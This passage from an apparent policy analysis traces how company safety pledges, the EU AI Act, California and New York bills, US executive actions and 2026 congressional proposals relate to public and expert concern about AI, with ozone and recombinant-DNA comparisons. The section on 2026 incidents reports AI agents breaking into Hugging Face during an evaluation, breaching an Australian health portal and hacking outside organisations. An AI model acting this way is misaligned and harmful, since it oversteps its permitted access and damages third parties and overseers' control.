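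Although the frameworks had no legal force, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that they became a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the EU. In those cases the companies' own rules came before the law and supplied some of its content. Safety-minded companies may have shown legislators what was possible, or the industry may have defined which rules legislators considered reasonable.

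### A promise withdrawn

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a more dangerous level of ability and the company did not yet have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, publish regular risk reports, and delay development only in narrower circumstances.

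Anthropic's leaders did not appear less worried about AI in public before they withdrew the promise. A month earlier, Amodei had published a 20,000-word warning about AI's imminent risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). This suggests that the promise did not depend only on how dangerous they thought AI was.

Anthropic attributed the change to competition and the lack of effective regulation (reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). In its policy document, the company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

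Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody pauses, 11% if it pauses alone, and 4% if everyone pauses. It should then refuse to pause alone and support a rule that makes everyone pause. It can therefore abandon a promise and call for regulation in the same year without changing its mind about the danger.

Critics can reply that the 11% is suspiciously convenient, because Anthropic estimates how much good its own participation does and would lose a great deal of money by stopping. OpenAI and Google were also already racing when Anthropic made its promise in 2023, so something else must have changed by 2026. Anthropic may have given up hope that rivals or governments would follow its example. Or the promise may have required little sacrifice in 2023, when the dangerous abilities seemed far away, and much more as models approached them. Both changes would have weakened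 the company's reasons to keep its promise.

Public relations explains the original promise better than it explains the withdrawal. A company concerned only with its image would have been better off keeping the promise and interpreting it loosely. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but thought breaking them openly was more honest than breaking them silently later. The decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control, which had no exception for competitors' actions.

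The industry's response to the pause letter in 2023 had been similar. Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, found that no major company had paused, even though their leaders openly acknowledged the risks. Meta and Anthropic had released new models in the meantime. What companies say about the danger has therefore been a poor guide to whether they would let rivals gain on them.

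### Calls to slow everyone down

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described political institutions as slow to act. That September he called for a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law to bring one about, though he still opposed a general pause. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI laboratories, and let government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

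On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company that improved its model without improving its score would never reach the limit.

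Neither proposal binds anyone yet, so both are public statements rather than governance changes. Amodei had expressed grave concern since at least January, so a sudden rise in his own alarm does not obviously explain the timing. By September, more than a thousand AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and AI was starting to rise among voters' priorities. The chief executives may have been responding to their staff, the public, or their newest models' capabilities, but the dates are too close together to tell which.

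Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Such rules could shut out smaller rivals, and Altman's record gives critics some support. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that within fifteen months Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Quartz also read Amodei's January essay partly as an attempt to position his company.

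In the companies' defence, Amodei's plan would let government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large risk to take just to hinder smaller competitors. The plan also follows from Anthropic's argument in February that a pause helps only if rivals pause too. But a company seeking protection from competitors could make the same argument, so the motive can't be judged from the proposals alone. It will be easier to judge by whether the companies keep supporting specific bills that would delay their most profitable models.

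The commitment companies actually made that autumn was much milder. On 9 November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Paris Call required little of its signers, as we would expect if companies avoid burdensome promises that don't bind rivals such as Google and Meta.

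## Frontier AI laws and executive orders, 2021 to 2026

Laws and executive orders leave a clearer record of drafts, votes and amendments than company promises do, so it is easier to see what had changed just before each decision. The table compares the main decisions with Pew's measurements of public concern in the United States, which are only a rough guide to European opinion.

| Decision | Date | Public concern beforehand | Apparent order |
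|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 | Not yet rising | Policy first |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Sharply higher than in December 2022 | Belief first |
| EU agrees rules for general-purpose models | December 2023 | Sharply higher | Belief first |
| California's governor vetoes a safety bill, SB 1047 | September 2024 | High and level | Policy did not follow belief |
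| President Trump revokes Biden's order | January 2025 | High and level | Policy reversed while belief held steady |
| California adopts a milder law, SB 53 | September 2025 | High and level | Policy changed while belief held steady |
| Washington forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | June 2026 | High and level | Policy changed while belief held steady |
| New bills in Congress | Autumn 2026 | Salience rising fast | Salience first, but no law yet |

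Americans' concern about AI stayed level while California rejected one AI safety law and adopted another. Over the same period, the federal government scrapped its AI rules and later began controlling the release of some models.

### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

In mid-2018, EU officials brought 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers to a Brussels hotel to advise them on AI. The group's 2019 report made 33 recommendations, including more oversight of tools that could harm people, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made AI a priority, and a team of ten began drafting a law. The experts gave their advice before officials drafted the law, as Haas's theory predicts, although officials had chosen the experts. Public alarm played no obvious part.

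The draft regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and mostly left the underlying models alone. Stuart Russell, who advised the Commission, objected in 20 pages of comments that the list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose models. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules that followed, so he has a reason to stress early warnings. But *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also dates the first calls for rules on general-purpose models to August 2021.

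These warnings led to the inclusion of general-purpose AI in the text, but with few firm duties. Under the member governments' position of December 2022, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. A later measure would specify how, after a consultation and an impact assessment, according to the European Commission's page on the position.

Members of the European Parliament had also debated the subject since the summer of 2022. Before ChatGPT's release, Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the law, argued that the law should cover these models, but others doubted that this was necessary. In May 2023 Tudorache said that ChatGPT had quickly removed those doubts, according to Chan's *In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*.

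The Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties directly on developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt for many purposes. Developers would have to show that they had identified foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. ChatGPT's release therefore helped turn a placeholder into obligations about two years after specialists had called for them, which is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows. Tudorache described a change among legislators who had seen the technology. He did not mention pressure from worried voters, but he may not have thought to.

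### What lobbying changed

In March 2023, Tudorache and his co-lead, Brando Benifei, proposed treating AI systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have put ChatGPT under the strictest rules short of a ban. Companies responded quickly. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament reported in 2023, up to mid-October. March was the busiest month, with 67.

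Industry and trade associations took part in 185 of the 277 meetings, or two-thirds, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. The imbalance was greater among senior Commission officials, who held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry and only one with academics or research institutes. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

By June, the Parliament had dropped the idea of treating all such systems as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying. The timing is consistent with that, but the number of meetings can't show which arguments persuaded members. The surge in meetings was also a reaction to the proposal, and companies were not its only critics. Axel Voss, a conservative member, said it would classify many harmless activities as high-risk.

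The companies did not get everything they wanted. Microsoft and OpenAI had urged the EU to regulate applications instead of models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy, fearing for their own start-ups, also opposed strict rules and pressed for codes of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in November that large technology companies had largely prevented the requirements it considered necessary. But a month later Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed in the final negotiations.

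During those talks the Commission had suggested a two-tier compromise, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, and the final law has a similar structure. Most developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Lobbying probably had more effect on how strict the rules were and which models they covered than on whether they existed.

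### A delay for some rules but not others

In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the AI Act for two years. That September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, also called for a pause, but only for the rules on high-risk uses (Euronews, 2025). On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying those rules.

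Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, linked the delay to resistance from large technology companies. *EU announces major digital and data simplification package*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, also points to pressure from inside and outside the EU and to Draghi's earlier report, which blamed complex regulation for Europe's weak competitiveness. The delay lasts 16 months for most high-risk systems, so the companies got much of what they wanted. It would also allow time for the relevant technical standards to be ready.

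The rules for general-purpose models, written largely after ChatGPT's release, stayed on schedule. Developers had to start complying in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce the rules from August 2026. One likely reason for the difference is that the high-risk rules affect many ordinary European businesses, while the model rules mainly affect a few large developers, most of them American. More than 20 companies had also signed a voluntary code on how to comply. If general alarm about AI had been protecting the law, we would expect it to have protected both sets of rules equally.

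The same amendment also tightened the law. The Council of the EU's timeline shows that legislators added a ban on AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent. They did so a few months after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced such images in large numbers. Within a year, legislators had loosened the law under pressure from business and tightened it in response to a visible scandal.

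### China, where votes cannot be the reason

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Chan reported that the draft required security assessments for products like ChatGPT. The final measures took effect that August, before Biden issued his order and the EU agreed on its law.

No Chinese official faced a competitive election, so electoral responsiveness can't explain how quickly China acted. A common cause is more plausible, since ChatGPT's release drew the attention of governments in very different political systems. The regulator could also build on the measures on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that it had issued on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out.

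Chinese officials may still have acted on beliefs about risk, but the rules suggest their main concern was political control. Generated content had to reflect "core socialist values". The final measures exempted research and systems that companies did not offer to the public in China, which made the rules easier for developers to accept. Even a government without competitive elections has to consider commercial interests, and it may also fear public anger. China's example therefore shows only that a country can regulate generative AI quickly without electoral pressure.

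### Two bills in California

California allows an unusually close comparison because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, considered two AI safety bills by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later, while national concern about AI hardly changed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Put safeguards in place against catastrophe and be able to shut models down | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and protect whistleblowers |
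| Enforcement | Liability for some severe harms, with a new state board for oversight | Civil penalties, which the state's attorney general can seek |
| AI companies | OpenAI and many others opposed it | Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI and Meta were mildly positive |
| Expert report | None commissioned by the governor | Published in June 2025 |
| Federal policy | Biden's executive order in force | Biden's executive order revoked |

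Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he accepted the danger, agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems could do.

His complaint about size probably wasn't decisive, because SB 53 also applies to models above a threshold of computing power (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it singles out large companies even more clearly.

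The content of the bills changed far more. SB 1047 originally required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. The bill that reached Newsom would also have made developers liable for some severe harms, such as cyberattacks (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published safety frameworks, so disclosure was a relatively small burden for them.

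Experts helped change the content. On the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted leaders in the field to help develop guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their report recommended "targeted interventions", and Wiener's office then amended SB 53 to follow it more closely. The amendments can be compared with the report, so they are better evidence of expert influence than a matching date would be. But Newsom chose the experts after rejecting a stricter bill, so their report may also have given him a respectable reason to sign a milder one.

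Other experts and campaigners had wanted more. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and its policy counsel called the veto a "dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release. Whether experts influenced California therefore depends on which experts are meant.

Industry could not always block a bill. Trade groups asked Newsom to reject SB 53, as they had with SB 1047, but he signed it. The industry was split over SB 53, however. Anthropic supported it, and two other large developers accepted it. Senior California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had also criticised SB 1047, which made that bill politically easier to veto.

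Federal policy probably also contributed. Newsom's 2024 veto message cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed and reorganised in 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, said the law filled a gap left by the federal government. But Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 either, as Newsom noted then, so federal inaction alone can't explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill.

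The two bills differ in so many ways that nobody can measure the effect of each difference. The milder content seems the most important because it also helps explain why the coalition changed. Newsom reversed his decision without any sign that he or the public had become more worried.

### New York and the spread of state laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its own law on frontier models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and signed it that December, about a week after President Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws.

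The similarity between the two laws fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that governments copy one another when an issue spreads. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a Brown University research centre, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions and report that proposals often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). If New York adopted rules partly because California had them, it could have done so without a rise in New Yorkers' concern.

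An earlier statistical study found no such copying. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. In their main analysis, each state scores 0 every year until it adopts its first AI law, then scores 1 and drops out. A simplified version of their model is:

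ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁U + b₂I + b₃D + …

Here *p* is the chance that a state adopts its first AI law in a given year, *U* is the state's unemployment rate, *I* is national inflation, and *D* indicates whether Democrats control the whole state government. For example, if a state has a 10% chance of adopting a law and *b₁* is −0.4, one extra percentage point of unemployment would lower that chance to about 7%.

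Parinandi and colleagues found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was higher. States under full Democratic control and states with larger economies were somewhat more likely to adopt them, though the evidence for both was weaker. Neither a neighbouring state's decision nor Donald Trump's vote share made a clear difference.

The study suggests that legislators avoided AI in hard times because voters might see it as a threat to jobs. If so, worry about AI delayed AI policy. But many of these laws promoted the industry instead of restricting it, and the study did not measure public concern about AI directly. Inflation is the same for every state in a given year, so six years of data contain at most six different inflation values. The pandemic raised unemployment and disrupted legislatures at the same time, which could explain part of the result even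 if legislators were not worried about voters.

In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi named consumer groups as the main promoters of consumer protection laws and technology companies as the main promoters of laws that encourage investment. He also said lawmakers found it hard to know what the public wanted from AI policy. This uncertainty gives organised groups more room to define the problem.

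### Federal rules withdrawn and then replaced

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. It came after the jump in public concern, but the White House was already preparing it in July. ChatGPT's release could have caused both the concern and the order.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Republicans had promised in their platform the previous July. A president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas delaying part of the AI Act required the Commission, the Parliament and the member governments to agree. Fear of AI may therefore have a more lasting effect when it leads to a law than when it leads to an executive order.

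Congress was less willing to remove state rules. In 2025 the House passed a measure to block states from regulating AI. One side in a narrow policy circle supported it, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The White House kept trying, with the December order against state laws and recommendations for national legislation in March 2026 (Institute for Family Studies, 2026).

In June 2026, however, the administration tightened control over the most advanced models. A new executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's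 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Public concern had hardly changed since Trump revoked Biden's order, so AI models' greater capabilities better explain this reversal. By that spring, models had become much better at cyberattacks. According to an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Anthropic's Mythos models led this change. Officials may have become more worried about security without prompting from voters.

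That remains an inference, because the administration has explained little. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. National security officials could also have wanted early access for their own purposes. But these controls came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the surge in AI's salience that autumn, so neither could have caused them.

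### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

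The date when people learn of an incident matters more for changes in belief than the date when it happens. The break-in had been reported by late July, but AI rose fastest among voters' priorities from September, when more incidents became public and prominent researchers gave their warnings.

The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, a date legislators had fixed in the 2024 law. Because this was just days after the break-in (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), the order of events alone would wrongly suggest that the EU was responding to the attack.

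The Commission can restrict models or fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

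By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response.

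California also relied on existing law. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Governments that already had legal powers could react within weeks, while Congress had to start with bills. The speed of a response therefore reflects earlier legislation as much as officials' alarm.

President Trump's public statements also changed, but not in a consistent direction. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",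 according to Bloomberg.

Trump's statements don't show whether he had become more worried or had softened his language because AI had become an election issue. None of them bound an AI company. The June controls were the most restrictive step his administration had taken, and they came while he was still dismissing the larger danger, so anyone judging his policy by his public statements would have missed them.

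### The midterms and the bills before Congress

Companies and safety campaigners spent heavily before the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favoured AI safeguards.

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, became a leading target of the industry's campaign and lost his bid for Congress. Other legislators might take his defeat as a warning, but one case can't show that the spending caused his loss. Bores then started an organisation to campaign on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll for this group.

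In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that voter surveys linked the result partly to concerns about AI and data centres. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both accounts can be right, because many Democratic voters may have worried about AI but chosen their candidate for other reasons.

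Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while those favouring safety did well, which suggests that the largest donors don't always win. But in an election with a strong national swing, groups can do well just by supporting candidates from the winning party. Legislators may still conclude that opposing the industry is safer than they had thought, and that belief could matter even if it is mistaken.

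By early December, members of Congress had made several far-reaching proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Create a regulator that could evaluate and block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
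| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Includes one Republican backer | Put government evaluators inside companies and let government limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development |

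Public demand for a regulator already existed in July, when Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* that a poll had found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency. Since then, AI had become more salient, and there was more evidence that agents could cause harm outside a company's own systems. The stricter bills also reflect older ideas. The original version of SB 1047, from February 2024, called for safety tests before release, and the Commerce Department had already kept two models off the market in June.

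If low salience kept the old Congress from passing a law, the new one is more likely to pass one. But Democrats take control only in January 2027, and any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. AI could drop down voters' list of priorities before then, as issues often do in Downs's cycle, while companies would still have good reason to lobby over the details.

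## Historical cases of scientific warnings and regulation

AI policy is too recent for anyone to know whether the warnings of 2023 and 2026 will produce lasting rules. Scientists earlier warned about the ozone layer, genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and cigarettes, and historians have had decades to work out what followed and why. Governments adopted some rules the day after scientists agreed on them, and others more than half a century after the first strong evidence.

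### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. The theory became widely known that September, when Molina and Rowland presented it at a national chemistry conference, according to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992).

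American shoppers and companies reacted before the federal government did. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in June 1975 the large aerosol maker Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. In September 1976, the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but its experts suggested waiting up to two years to learn more before restricting sprays, Time's *Ozone Alert* reported. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and ordered it in March 1978. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) shows that CFC releases from sprays had fallen 41% before the ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

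For spray cans, expert warnings came first, followed by public concern and then federal policy. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) suggests that people responded so readily because they could easily picture skin cancer and giving up spray cans was no great hardship.

Most of Western Europe had the same scientific evidence but did not follow the American ban. The European public was fairly indifferent, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. Because Europe had both weaker public concern and stronger industry resistance, the comparison can't show which mattered more. It does show that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to produce a ban.

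In the early 1980s the scientific case for regulation weakened. New reports from the National Academy lowered the estimate of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. Members of the American negotiating team said in 1982 that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known this in 1977. Action on other uses of CFCs stalled, as we would expect if experts' beliefs drove policy. But President Reagan, who took office in 1981, was sceptical of new regulation generally, so it might have stalled anyway.

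In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The convention was therefore not a response to news of the ozone hole.

The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed people before scientists knew its cause. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), the British team that reported the hole blamed CFCs without proof. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

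On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Research flights produced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, but the results appeared just after the signing. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel confirmed the link and found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Sunstein lists this panel among the assessments that helped lead to the treaty, but its findings came six months after the signing.

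The governments that signed the treaty did have scientific evidence to act on. According to a detailed international assessment in 1986, continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Before the treaty, scientists broadly agreed about the long-term danger, though not about what was happening over Antarctica.

### Scientists, DuPont or American self-interest

Haas gives much of the credit for the ozone rules to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. In his account, they affected how soon the rules came and how strict they were, by persuading individuals and by gaining control of some of the channels governments used to make decisions. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and so changed the choices facing every other government and company. Haas relied on official files and more than 35 interviews.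 Most of the interviews took place after the treaty had become a celebrated success, so some interviewees may have overestimated their own part in it.

Events at DuPont provide some support for this account. In June 1986 company scientists Joe Steed and Mac McFarland modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further, and in September the company publicly backed international limits. McFarland was later the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. When the panel reported, he and Steed recommended nearly eliminating CFC production, and within a week DuPont announced a complete phase-out.

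Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's commercial interests. The company's main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition, but customers would not buy them while cheap CFCs were available. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. DuPont also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty, and it had already seen American producers lose an estimated 20% of the world market when the United States banned CFC sprays without most of Europe.

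Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, adds that DuPont had identified the leading substitute for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. He also cites Karen Litfin's point that companies had little reason to develop substitutes without regulation, while many people thought regulation impossible without the promise of substitutes. In AI, nobody can yet sell a substitute that does the same work as a frontier model without the same risks.

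DuPont's commercial interests made CFC regulation easier to accept, but they do not explain why the company changed its position when it did. Well before 1986, CFCs were barely profitable and DuPont knew of possible substitutes. Yet in the early 1980s it stopped funding its research on substitutes and resisted regulation. The main changes in 1985 and 1986 were the discovery of the ozone hole, the new scientific assessments and the growing threat of American rules.

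DuPont said that it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, in which case it would have had less need to discuss the money by 1988.

Sunstein focuses on what the American government stood to gain. In 1987 Reagan's officials disagreed about whether to support large cuts in CFCs. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls. Both the council and the EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165. By these estimates, the United States would have gained from making the Montreal Protocol's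 cuts even if no other country had joined.

Sunstein's account depends partly on Haas's. The forecast of five million deaths came from the scientists' theory, and if officials had not believed the theory, they would have seen only the costs of controlling CFCs. Expert beliefs therefore helped determine what officials thought was in the United States' interest. If experts have influence in this way, their influence should be weaker when acting on their beliefs looks expensive.

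Pielke doubts that public opinion was an important cause of the Montreal Protocol. In a poll from December 1987 and January 1988, Americans ranked ozone loss 14th among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. But the poll took place about three months after the treaty was signed, when some people may have thought governments were already dealing with the problem. Pielke's argument also fits the treaty better than the earlier US ban on CFC sprays, since American consumers had turned away from CFCs before federal agencies acted.

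### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces together, making recombinant DNA. They often put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared they might accidentally create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm over this research to a telephone call in June 1971. The microbiologist Robert Pollack objected to an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned with a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed the riskiest part. Two years later, scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers of recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One could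 give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell.

Every laboratory observed this voluntary moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Only four or five voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had served on the committee that called for the moratorium.

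The next day, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fuller guidelines in June 1976 required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The public had heard of genetic engineering before the scientists acted. The media discussed it widely in the early 1970s, often as something sinister, according to the history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. But the public argument over whether to allow these particular experiments came mostly after Asilomar. On the day in June 1976 that NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about a research ban that would have affected Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry,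 A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). In July the council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

Cambridge then asked seven residents, none of whom had done biological research, to hear both sides. They recommended allowing the work under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines, and the city made those rules law in 1977. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws. Congress debated several bills but passed none.

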